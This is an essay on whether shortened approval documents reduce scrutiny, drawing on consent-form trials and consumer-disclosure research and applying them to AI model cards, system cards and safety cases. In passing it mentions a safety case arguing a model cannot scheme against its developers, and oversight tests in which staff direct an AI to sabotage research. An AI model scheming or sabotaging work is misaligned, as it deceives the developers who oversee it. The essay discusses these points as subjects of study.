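# Short approval documents and the depth of review given to AI deployments

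## What approval documents are and how their length could affect review

An approval document is the text an approver relies on when deciding whether to allow something. The approver is the person or body whose consent, vote or signature allows it to go ahead. Examples of approval documents include the consent form a patient signs before joining a drug trial, the application a police officer submits to a judge for a search warrant, and the document executives at an AI company read before releasing a model.

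Whoever wants the approval usually writes the document. Researchers draft their own consent forms and their own applications to the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve human-subjects research in the United States before it starts. AI developers report on their own models. Foreign-intelligence surveillance orders in the US show how heavily an approver can rely on the applicant. An FBI agent assembles the facts, a Justice Department lawyer turns them into an application, and a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on it without hearing from the other side. The agent must keep a file of evidence for every factual statement, but according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the court relies on the government's declaration that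 the facts are sound.

A compressed approval document is one that somebody has deliberately shortened, summarised or reduced to a form so that the approver can decide quickly. This may reduce scrutiny, meaning how thoroughly the approver examines the proposal. However, it is not obvious whether an official who reads all of a two-page form reviews the proposal better or worse than one who reads two pages of a 200-page report.

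### Who the approver is

Trial volunteers decide for themselves whether to accept a risk, and they may refuse for any reason or none. Most have no training in the subject of the form. Judges and ethics committee members know the type of document well and can send one back for changes, but they also see a great many, and judges approve many warrants in minutes. Their decisions affect other people, who suffer if a reviewer misses something.

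Company executives sign approval documents for an organisation that built the product and hopes to sell it, though they can question the people who ran the tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. There may be several decisions about one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

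These differences limit how well a finding about one kind of document applies to another. The randomised trials comparing short and long consent forms tested volunteers, or people imagining themselves as volunteers. An executive who can telephone the evaluation team is in a different position from a patient reading a consent form, so a result from one is at best weak evidence about the other.

### The documents that go with AI systems

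A model card is a structured description of an AI model's intended use, test results and limits. The original proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), called for "short documents" with results broken down by conditions such as age, sex or skin type. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that drafts such cards, still lists intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations as the core contents. A system card is the longer report on capabilities, safety tests and safeguards that an AI company publishes with a model release. Some release documents now exceed 200 pages.

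A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases can become long because they may analyse each component as well as the whole system. Under the definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the argument must be about the outcome, so it is not enough to show only that the design meets a standard or that the tests used the best techniques. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases for training its most advanced models as an aspiration. A dissent report is a written critique of a safety case by someone who did not write it, and the safety case's authors must respond to it.

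Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and most approvals are mainly a decision to accept it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why the residual risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The company publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches, after people inside the company have made their decision. But the system card may be the main approval document available to a hospital or government agency deciding whether to use the model.

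### Why people shorten them

The plainest reason is that longer documents take more time to read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, below the 300 that textbooks had long repeated. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The table uses these speeds to estimate reading times for documents of four lengths. The two middle lengths come from *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents*, which examined the consent forms for four COVID-19 vaccine trials and proposed a shorter alternative.

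| Document | Words | At 175 a minute | At 238 a minute | At 300 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short memo | 1,800 | 10 min | 8 min | 6 min |
| Proposed shorter vaccine-trial form | 2,960 | 17 min | 12 min | 10 min |
| Average vaccine-trial form | 8,333 | 48 min | 35 min | 28 min |
| Very long report | 100,000 | 9.5 hours | 7 hours | 5.6 hours |

These times are for reading every word once, without stopping to check a figure or go back a page. Careful study probably takes longer. Brysbaert cites an older estimate by the reading researcher Carver of 200 words a minute for people who expect a test on the text and 138 for people memorising it, but doubts that readers really have separate "gears" like these. At 200 words a minute, the very long report takes more than eight hours, a full working day for one approver.

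Documents also grow for reasons unrelated to what the approver needs. People consulted for *Informed consent in dementia research* accepted that ethics committees may require certain details, but worried that these were not the ones that mattered to participants. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe existing forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level. Some of the length may therefore be padding that an editor could cut without harming anyone, though it is difficult to know which part.

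### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that approvers will pay closer attention to a short document, because their time is limited and they will read a document that fits within it. A participant in the dementia consultation said of the long form that, as a carer, "I wouldn't read it all". This person would have flicked through the opening and signed.

The opposite expectation is that shortening a document removes information the approver needs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes outside experts' review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly working against its developers). It warns that unless developers provide enough material, such a review becomes "a high-level reaction to a public paper". This evidence comes from one review rather than an experiment, but the reviewers were specialists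 trying to test a real safety argument, so they resemble AI approvers much more closely than trial volunteers do. Brevity may also act as a signal, since an approver who sees one line under "risks" might reasonably infer that somebody has already looked into them and found little to report.

Both expectations could be wrong, because length alone may change little. Researchers had voiced each of them about consent forms before *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* compared the two kinds of form with more than 4,000 volunteers and found no difference in comprehension. *Ignore the Writing* (2026), a proposal for reforming academic peer review, makes a similar point about expert readers. Machine learning conferences have for years combined short page limits with unlimited appendices, but the proposal says their reviewing is in worse trouble than anyone else's, because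 the limits changed the text and not the reviewers' task. It offers no measurements for this. It proposes a 1,500-word brief for people to judge, with an appendix of any length that AI models check. This resembles a layered document, which has a short front part for every reader and links each statement there to fuller evidence.

### Following one flaw through the process

Suppose a proposal has a flaw. For the approver to catch it, the writers have to state it in the document, and the approver has to read that passage, recognise the problem and act on it by refusing or demanding a change. Multiplying the chances of the four steps, each on condition that the one before it happened, gives:

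chance a flaw is caught = stated × read × recognised × acted on

The formula is only a device for exposition, and the figures in this example are invented.

| | Stated | Read | Recognised | Acted on | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long document | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| Short document | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 17.3% |

The short document omits more than half of the flaws, and the approver catches none of those. But the approver, who reads the short document, still catches twice as many flaws as with the long one. With these figures, the short document stays ahead as long as it states more than 20% of the flaws.

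The result depends on the large gap in reading, and real gaps can be much smaller. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, 53.2% of the volunteers given the short form said they had read at least half of it, compared with 46.6% of those given the standard form, and the difference was not statistically significant. These shares are only a rough substitute for the chance of reading the passage that contains the flaw. If they replace 0.9 and 0.2, the short document must state about 79% of the flaws to do as well as the long one.

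A short document can also make flaws harder to recognise, because it leaves out detail or looks reassuring. If this cuts the chance of recognising a flaw from 0.6 to 0.3, the short document's advantage in the table disappears. The formula also counts every flaw equally, so the result is still 17.3% when a document includes four minor problems out of ten and omits the fatal one.

### How to measure scrutiny, and what each measure misses

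Reading time is easy to record, but it is better evidence that someone didn't read a document closely than that they did. *Interactive Informed Consent* reports on a study in an emergency department where a research assistant described a survey aloud and then gave people a two-page consent form. Only 53% of those who agreed to take part read the form at all, and most of those readers spent less than a minute on it. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a minute is enough for about half a page. But these people had just heard the study explained, and their reading times don't show how much they already knew. A long reading time doesn't show that the reader understood the document, either. When researchers rely on patients' own estimates of their reading time, as in *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials*, faulty memory is a further problem.

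Comprehension tests are a more relevant measure. *Interactive Informed Consent* also cites a 1982 study of patients in Veterans Administration hospitals, all with signed consent forms on file, in which 28% did not know that they were research subjects. A test can reveal that kind of gap but not what the writers left out, and a reader may understand a danger and sign anyway. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". They propose that the responsible staff explain their work to independent auditors, without AI help, and that AI development stop if they cannot. No frontier laboratory has yet piloted the scheme.

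A more direct method is to plant known faults in a document and count how many the approver finds. This tests reading and recognition together. However, the experimenter chooses the faults, which may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may read more carefully than usual if they suspect a test. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar method for AI companies, in which staff direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. They point out that this mainly tests automated monitoring and gives little evidence about what the people in charge understand.

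Ordinary work leaves a record of reviewers' questions, comments and required changes. Bodkin and colleagues used one such record, human comments on proposed code changes in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line as in early 2024 on changes with detectable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. Yet the share of changes without detectable AI use that got a formal human review held at about 80%, so counting reviews alone would have shown no decline for those changes. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures as a reason to investigate and not as proof of poorer understanding, because the volume of code had also risen steeply and a line of routine code may need less comment.

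The approval rate is probably the least informative figure, though outsiders quote it most readily. A high rate may result from a careless approver, from good applications, or from weak ones being dropped before a formal decision. Press reports often noted that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved over 99% of applications. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied in a letter to the Senate that the figure counted only final applications. The government altered many beforehand and withheld others, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. Over three months of that year, the court's inquiries or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Walton conceded that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantive and whether the court alone had caused it.

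Even a court that often demands changes can miss errors. The inspector general later compared 29 applications that the same court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019 with the FBI's supporting files, and found breaches of the FBI's accuracy procedures in every one. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors in these applications to the court and considered four of them material. A judge could have read an application closely and asked good questions without being able to tell that the FBI's file did not support a statement in it.

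## Shortened consent forms in medical research

Medical researchers have run experiments on shorter consent forms since at least 1969. That year Epstein and Lasagna asked 44 hospital employees to read a consent form for an imaginary study. Those who got a shorter version scored 67% on a test of understanding, compared with 45% for those who got the standard one.

Later trials gave weaker and less consistent results. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed the randomised trials they found up to September 2010. Of 22 attempts to improve the form itself, mostly by shortening, simplifying or reformatting it, nine raised comprehension significantly. The reviewers were still unsure whether shorter forms were even as good as longer ones, and asked for trials comparing the two directly.

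### The START trial

The largest such comparison took place inside START, an international trial of whether people with HIV should begin drug treatment immediately or wait. For *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady and colleagues prepared a 1,821-word alternative to START's standard form of 5,927 words. They simplified sentences, cut repetition and moved information into tables and bulleted lists. The new form was 69% shorter but only slightly easier to read, at a US school grade level of 9.2 instead of 10.3. Sponsors and review committees worried about the risks of telling people less, which made the form harder to simplify.

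Both forms covered every element that the regulations require, but the concise form left out some detail. Its section on risks was 211 words long, compared with 616 in the standard form. It omitted the risk that someone at home or at work would notice the medicines and realise that the participant had HIV. Both forms covered drug resistance, but only the standard form included the consequence that a person could have fewer usable medicines later, when the danger of illness was higher.

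The researchers randomised whole clinics instead of individual patients, a method called cluster randomisation. A nurse who used both forms might have repeated explanations from one when discussing the other. Half of the 154 clinics used the standard form and half used the concise one. Patients at one clinic share the same staff and often a similar background, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred patients from a hundred clinics. The analysis has to allow for this, particularly because the START clinics contributed between one and 326 participants each.

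The main test question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. The right answer was by a random method, like flipping a coin, and 82.0% of the standard group and 80.2% of the concise group chose it. The researchers used a non-inferiority test because a small or noisy trial can miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference would not have shown that the two forms were equally good. They decided beforehand that the concise form would pass if they could rule out its being more than 7.5 percentage points worse. After adjusting for differences between clinics, they estimated that the concise form did 0.75 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better.

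The concise form therefore passed, but the margin was a judgement. In a large enough trial, a form that was 7 points worse would also pass, even though 70 more people in every thousand would misunderstand how their treatment was assigned.

The median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with either form. Fewer participants found the concise form too long (10.7%, compared with 19.2% for the standard form). But with both forms, about one in five participants joined without understanding that their treatment would be chosen at random.

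Several other factors were associated with larger differences than the choice of form was. At clinics that always mailed the form to people before their visit, 86.0% answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 77.9% at other clinics. The gap was still 5.8 points after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The gap by education was larger, with 73.4% correct among people who had not finished high school and 93.3% among those with postgraduate training. Clinics were not randomly assigned to mail the form, so those that did may simply have been better organised. A randomised trial of mailing would be inexpensive.

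### Smaller trials, and a form edited by patients

*Comprehension and Informed Consent* (Stunkel, Benson and colleagues, 2010) also reports a trial with real volunteers, who were joining a Pfizer bioequivalence study, which compares how the body absorbs different versions of a drug. Each received either Pfizer's standard consent form or a concise, easier one. Of the 139 people approached, 138 completed a 36-item questionnaire, and average comprehension was about the same in the two groups. With so few people, a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The researchers were surprised that volunteers who joined for the money understood the study significantly better than the others.

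*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, which also randomised by cluster, tested the forms in a real genetic study. The short form did at least as well as the standard one, or comparably, on almost every measure, including what people remembered, how much they trusted the researchers and how many agreed to take part. Together with START, these trials make it hard to argue that a competently shortened form does much damage to a volunteer's understanding, but they give little reason to expect that shortening alone will improve it.

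In all three, professionals decided what to cut. Krishnamurti and Argo (2016), in *A Patient-Centered Approach to Informed Consent*, let patients decide. They recruited 118 people online who said they had asthma and gave each of them part of a 17-page consent form for an asthma drug trial. The participants highlighted the information they would most want to keep and rated how much each piece would affect their decision about joining the trial. The researchers kept what at least two-thirds of them rated as relevant.

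Patients kept only 44 of the form's 322 sentences, a cut of 86%. After the researchers restored a few sentences for context, the new form was five pages long. The patients' version reduced the number of sentences reassuring people about the security of their information from 63 to two. Sentences about less serious side effects fell from 15 to eight, but they made up a much larger share of the form than before.

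The patients also discarded the information about other available treatments and their benefits and risks, even though good-practice guidelines for trials require it. They said it would not affect their decision, perhaps because people with asthma already knew their alternatives. But a reader can't easily tell how much a missing fact would have mattered, and a form built entirely from readers' preferences can leave out something that an expert would insist on.

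Krishnamurti and Argo then brought 83 people with asthma into a laboratory and gave them the long form, the short form or a video with the same content as the short form. Readers of the short form reported more engagement, averaging 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 for the long form. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly, averaging 8.5 out of 13 compared with 7.7, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial was small, and the participants only imagined enrolling in a study.

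### Three forms for one stroke trial

In March 2026 Emanuel and colleagues published a trial that comes closer to showing when a consent form is too short. They started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention study. They rewrote it as a 14-page form with simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and a graphic timeline of visits. They also made a three-page form based on a summary template from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials in the United States.

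The researchers randomised 334 members of an online survey panel to one of the three and asked them to imagine being a patient who might join. Each page had a timer to discourage skipping, and nobody could go back. Participants then answered 14 comprehension questions from memory.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
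| US school grade level | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Correctly named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Wanted more on study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Overall comprehension was higher with the medium form than with either of the others. It was slightly higher with the short form than with the long one, but that difference was well within what chance could produce. Emanuel and colleagues had expected the medium form to do best, but had not publicly registered that prediction before the trial.

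Readers of the long, 21-page form got about a third of the questions wrong, and fewer than a third could name the drug's most common risk. Yet 93% felt well informed, almost the same share as in the group that did best. Asking readers whether they felt informed would not have revealed these gaps in their understanding.

In response to the results, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already put elements of the medium form into their global templates.

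### Why the results differ

START found no difference between a long form and a short one, while the stroke trial found a gain of almost 14 points from a moderate cut. One likely reason is that the START participants were deciding whether to join a real trial. Of the 22 improved forms in the review by Nishimura and colleagues, 15 were tested with an imaginary study, and eight of those significantly raised comprehension. Seven were tested in a real study, and only one of those did. That form had been changed so that people had to opt out of the study instead of opting in, and it had not been shortened.

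The review's pooled figures follow the same pattern. Because the trials used different tests, the reviewers converted each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The average gain was 2.23 in eight simulated trials and 0.57 in three real trials, where the confidence interval just included zero. Neither figure is strong evidence, because results varied so much across the trials of improved forms that an average hardly describes any of them.

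Real studies also have staff who explain the trial. About half the START clinics usually spent an hour or more talking each person through it. A nurse can supply what the short form leaves out and point to what is hard to find in the long one, so the conversation may remove any difference the form would make. The review supports this, because improved forms made a large difference when nobody from the study team was present and little or none when somebody was, although only two trials had somebody present. Emanuel and colleagues chose an online panel partly to remove this influence, which isolates the effect of the document better but makes their study less like real consent.

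The shorter forms also differed from the originals in ways other than length. START's concise form cut more than two-thirds of the words but lowered the reading level by only about one grade, and comprehension did not change. The medium stroke form cut 44% of the words, lowered the reading level by nearly five grades, and added tables and a timeline, and comprehension rose. Koonrungsesomboon, Teekachunhatean and colleagues (2015) randomised 550 volunteers in *Improved participants' understanding in a healthy volunteer study* and also found an advantage for a redesigned form over a conventional one that an ethics committee had already approved. It seems quite possible that plain wording and good layout explain most of the improvement attributed to shorter length.

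The comparison between the medium and short stroke forms comes closest to testing length alone, because both were easy to read and used tables and timelines. Readers of the three-page short form scored ten points lower than readers of the 14-page medium form. Readers of the medium form did significantly better on three questions, and more readers of the short form wanted to know about study procedures. The simplest explanation is that the short form condensed or omitted some of the answers.

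The stroke trial may also have put the long form at a disadvantage, because readers had to answer from memory, which is harder after 7,080 words than after 1,376. Someone with the document in front of them could look up the most common risk in a minute or so.

### The key-information rule

US regulators have tried to get the benefits of a short consent form while keeping the long one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), consent must begin with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help people understand why they might or might not want to take part. This requirement is part of the revised Common Rule, which governs research that the federal government funds or conducts. According to *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?*, the government first proposed the revisions in 2011 and published the final version in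 January 2017. They took effect on 21 January 2019, although officials still call them the 2018 requirements.

SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research ethics, hoped the rule would fundamentally change consent. It called the writing of consent forms "stagnant and overburdened with competing purposes", but noted that consent as a whole must still present enough detail. The rule therefore produces something close to a layered document.

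In March 2024 HHS, the US health department, issued draft guidance written jointly by the FDA and HHS's research-protection office. The draft recommends an opening section of no more than a few pages in most cases, which need not include every required element of consent. Researchers could ask prospective participants which elements they consider key, much as Krishnamurti and Argo did. The draft suggests page numbers or hyperlinks linking each key point to the fuller discussion. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's own version of the rule was still a proposal when the draft appeared. Brigham Young University's ethics board, the BYU IRB, encourages but does not require a key-information section in studies that only the FDA regulates.

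*Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues, 2023) examined 102 forms from federally funded treatment trials that began after the rule took effect, and found a readily identifiable key-information section in 76 of them. These sections averaged 1.3 pages, about a tenth of the form. On average they were hardly easier to read than the forms they introduced (grade 9.6 against 10.0), and 28% were harder. Forms with such a section averaged 12.6 pages, and those without one averaged 9.9. The two groups covered different kinds of trial, so the difference doesn't show that the rule lengthened the forms, but there is no sign here that adding a short opening led researchers to trim the rest.

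More seriously, 14% of the sections did not give the main reasons against joining, and 20% did not give the main reasons for joining, although the regulation requires little else. An ethics committee had presumably approved these forms despite the omissions, even though checking them was part of its job.

Gelinas and colleagues did not test whether the new sections helped anyone understand the trials better, and evidence on that remains thin. *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit*, from 2025, still describes evidence-based recommendations for using key-information pages as limited. The three-page stroke form provides some indirect evidence, since it came from the FDA's template, but Emanuel and colleagues tested it alone rather than as the opening of a longer form.

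They tested it that way because, according to an earlier study they cite, participants who receive a short summary with a standard form routinely ignore the standard form. If that is common, many participants read only the opening section, and the detail after it protects them only if somebody else reads it. An opening section that gives no reasons against joining is then much more worrying than it would be if participants went on to read the rest.

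### Volunteers compared with other approvers

All these trials tested whether readers had absorbed a form's contents, not whether they could find faults in it, and none of the forms contained a planted fault. A volunteer could answer all 14 of the stroke trial's questions correctly and still miss a flaw in the trial, such as a sample too small to be useful or a gap in safety monitoring. The trials are therefore evidence about whether an approver reads and retains a document, but only weak evidence about whether the approver would recognise a flaw.

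Comprehension tests can also overlook omissions, such as START's missing warning that other people might discover a participant's HIV status. Any harm from that omission would fall on participants who had not thought of the risk themselves, and it might never show up in an average.

The people who wrote these short forms were trying to inform their readers, and they knew that someone would measure how well readers understood them. A product team that wants a launch approved has a different incentive. It could use the same simple words and neat tables but leave out an awkward test result. Reviewers could then understand the document well and still not know about that result.

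If asthma patients would rather read about side effects than data security, that is largely their choice, because the data is theirs. But cutting a report on an AI system down to the parts that executives or officials say they find useful could remove the parts that matter to the people who bear the risk.

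## Simplified disclosures for investors, patients and internet users

The consent-form trials mostly measured what people understood. Researchers who study consumer disclosures, the information that companies give their customers, have also recorded what people did next, such as which investment they chose or how much they revealed about themselves. The person giving approval in these experiments is an ordinary customer. Outside the laboratory, the disclosure's writer is usually a company that hopes the customer will agree.

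### The summary prospectus

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy shares or bonds. American funds must provide a prospectus, which sometimes runs to hundreds of pages, and two-thirds of investors do not read it before buying. In December 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, proposed letting them send a summary of two to four pages instead, with the full version available on request. The SEC expected this to help investors make better-informed decisions and to make funds compete harder.

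Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested summary prospectuses on 186 non-academic staff at Harvard. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four share funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. A third received full prospectuses, a third received summaries, and a third received summaries but could ask for the full versions. Everyone received 0.1% of the final value of one of their two portfolios, or about $100, after either a month or a year.

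People with the full prospectuses took 31.2 minutes on average, and people with summaries took 22.5. The two groups' portfolios did not differ significantly in fees or past returns, and the summary readers were no more confident in their choices. Very few people who could ask for a full prospectus did. Even the slower group spent less than four minutes on each of the eight funds, including time filling in the forms. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, that is enough time to read fewer than 1,000 words, so the summaries probably saved people some skimming and very little careful reading.

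Both groups also paid too much in loads, the one-off fees many funds charge for buying or selling. Participants investing for a month chose funds with loads averaging 3%, two percentage points above the lowest on offer. To make up for those two points in a month, a fund would have to outperform a cheaper one by an implausible 24 points a year. The summary listed fees near the top, but its readers did no better.

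The mistake cost each participant only about $2, so they had little reason to try hard to avoid it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a difference in fees of a few tenths of a percentage point. But it shows why equal performance is a weak test of a summary, since this one did as well as a long document that people were using badly.

### Simpler privacy notices

Most people online never open the text. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study of browsing in more than 90,000 American households, where one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. Specialists may not be much more diligent as customers. In a small survey of computer security professionals, fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited.

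Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether better design would help. They ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, or a blank screen. The policy was the same in all six, but some versions followed more of the standard advice on clear titles, concrete examples, active language and readable type. The best-designed version stated outright that the researchers would sell respondents' data and give it to insurance companies. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tried a short warning box, like the nutrition label on food.

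The redesigned notices and the box made little difference to what people understood, what rights they expected to have or how much they revealed. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents were very pleased with the policy, and those who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that disclosures of this kind fail. He and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that matched his opinion, so they circulated a draft of the paper before they had any data.

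In *The Failure of Transparency*, Ben-Shahar (2017) told Congress that consumers do not read the warning in any format. That fits the results, though some respondents may have read the warning and trusted a medical survey anyway.

Even when people read a disclosure, its wording may not change their views. In a study described by the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz and Kugler asked 1,441 Americans to read extracts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some read older, vague versions and others read explicit ones. There was evidence that they read closely, but the level of detail had no measurable effect on their views. Many believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the text they had read was too vague to say so. Strahilevitz suggests that ordinary readers rely on their experience of what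 companies do and assume that it is allowed.

Another problem with layered documents is that readers may not open the second layer. Svirsky (2025) ran an experiment in which people could trade privacy for small amounts of money. Some saw the trade-off directly, while for others it was hidden. Even people who would otherwise have paid for privacy gave up their data when they could avoid looking at what they were giving up. Hiding the setting had much less effect during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data, but a month later the effect was as large as before. An executive who wants to launch a product might have a similar reason not to open a link to an unwelcome test result.

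The Behavioural Insights Team recommends telling customers how long a text will take to read, which raises the number who open it.

### The drug facts box

American drug companies advertise prescription medicines directly to the public. Their print advertisements include a page called the "brief summary", which covers side effects but usually gives no figures for how well the drug works. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) propose a one-page table showing how people fared with and without the drug.

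They and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. In the first, 231 people saw the same advertisements for two heartburn drugs, but one group got the boxes in place of the brief summary (HCPLive, 2009). The researchers invented the drugs' names but used real data, in which one drug clearly outperformed the other. Of those given the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those given the brief summary.

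Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* gives further results from the two trials, the second of which was on drugs for heart disease. The table also includes a later trial with 2,944 people, in which the researchers added short explanations to the box.

| What the researchers added | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts box | Chose the better heartburn drug | 31% | 68% |
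| Facts box | Recognised that it was "a lot more effective" | 8% | 70% |
| Facts box | Knew how much a statin reduced heart-attack risk | 9% | 72% |
| Explanation of indirect measures of benefit | Chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol | 59% | 71% |
| Explanation of the uncertain safety of new drugs | Chose the older of two equally effective drugs | 34% | 53% |

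Without the box, 65% of people overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more. The last two rows are particularly useful for deciding how much to shorten a document, because in those cases the researchers improved people's choices by adding words.

Schwartz and Woloshin co-founded a company, Informulary, and own shares in it, so independent tests of the fact box format are valuable. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, also noted that earlier research had mostly compared fact boxes with documents that contained different information, so nobody could tell whether the table or its contents had helped.

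They gave 2,305 UK adults identical information about either antibiotics for ear infections or the flu vaccine, as a table or as ordinary text. People with the table answered 79.6% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for the text. Most of that advantage had gone six weeks later, when the table group recalled 29.8% of the answers and the text group 27.7%. Almost the same share of each group would recommend the treatment to a relative (63.4% with the table and 61.3% with the text). These similar rates don't show that the table failed, since both treatments had benefits and harms and neither choice was clearly right. But they do suggest that the layout alone did not make so many people switch heartburn drugs.

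### Why the box changed choices

The box gave people information that was missing from the standard material. The heartburn advertisements, for example, did not show how much better one drug was. The summary prospectus and the redesigned privacy notices mainly repeated what the longer or clumsier versions already contained, and shortening a text does little for people who were ignoring it anyway.

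The box also gave people a number they could use immediately. Patients choosing a heartburn drug want to know how many people got relief, and they could compare that number across the two tables. A fund's load is of little use until investors also consider how long they plan to hold the fund. Stating each fund's total cost over one month in dollars might have changed more portfolios, but Beshears and colleagues did not test this.

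The design of the experiments may explain part of the contrast. The heartburn trial asked people to compare two drugs, so they had a reason to study the page. Respondents to the survey on sexual behaviour merely encountered the notice on their way to the questions. The trials therefore show that people can use a drug facts box when they look at it, but not how many would look at one in a magazine. A company can require an executive to read a document before signing it, which makes the executive more like the participants in the heartburn trial.

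Comparable numbers can also lead people to focus on the wrong information. Beshears and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano, who gave people very short summaries comparing a fund with similar ones. The summaries made people pay more attention to past performance, which is a poor guide to future returns. The funds were fictional and nobody invested any money, but an AI company that puts its benchmark score beside its competitors' scores could similarly draw an approver's attention to the benchmark, even if it has little to do with the deployment's risks.

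### The dispute over mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that requiring disclosure, the most common legal technique for protecting people's autonomy, does not work. Ben-Shahar testified that people do not read disclosures, that those who do often cannot understand them, and that even when the wording is simple, people lack the experience to turn complicated information into a good decision.

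He added that disclosures accumulate. By one estimate, reading every privacy notice a typical person receives in a year would take 76 days of full-time work, so ignoring them is rational. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because almost no one in politics opposes it, and they blame each failure on details, such as a notice that was too long or came too late.

Ben-Shahar argues that simplifying disclosures does not solve the problem, because the decisions themselves are complex. A short notice leaves out risks, and a full one is unmanageable. His *Beyond Disclosure* gives the example of a mortgage, where a borrower has to understand margins, discounts, caps on rates and payments, and how the payment might change relative to future income. For personal data, Ben-Shahar would prefer prohibitions, taxes and liability for leaks.

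Other scholars think it is too early to give up on disclosure. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb calls the best architecture for disclosure "TBD" (to be determined). *A Bad Education* takes a middle position. It counts a disclosure as valuable if it alerts people to something that matters to them without making them overreact, and it reports experiments that separate valuable disclosures from useless ones. Most of the privacy disclosures that regulators require turned out to be wasteful, which supports Ben-Shahar on privacy but not on disclosure in general.

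In the drug facts box trials, the share of people choosing the better drug more than doubled, which makes it hard to accept Ben-Shahar's statement to Congress that disclosure had failed "without exception in every domain of consumer protection". His point about accumulation is stronger, because a trial of one disclosure cannot show what happens when people receive hundreds. That point also applies to professional approvers, since a committee member who is able to understand a two-page form may still stop paying attention by the fortieth one.

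### What a discloser can leave out

The person who shortens a document decides which facts to keep. *Understanding Privacy Policies* found that the average policy complied with only 39% of the guidelines that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, issued in 2012. Companies were less likely to include terms that would cost them money or restrict their actions. The pattern varied by market. Adult websites gave the clearest notice, so companies sometimes disclose more when their customers care.

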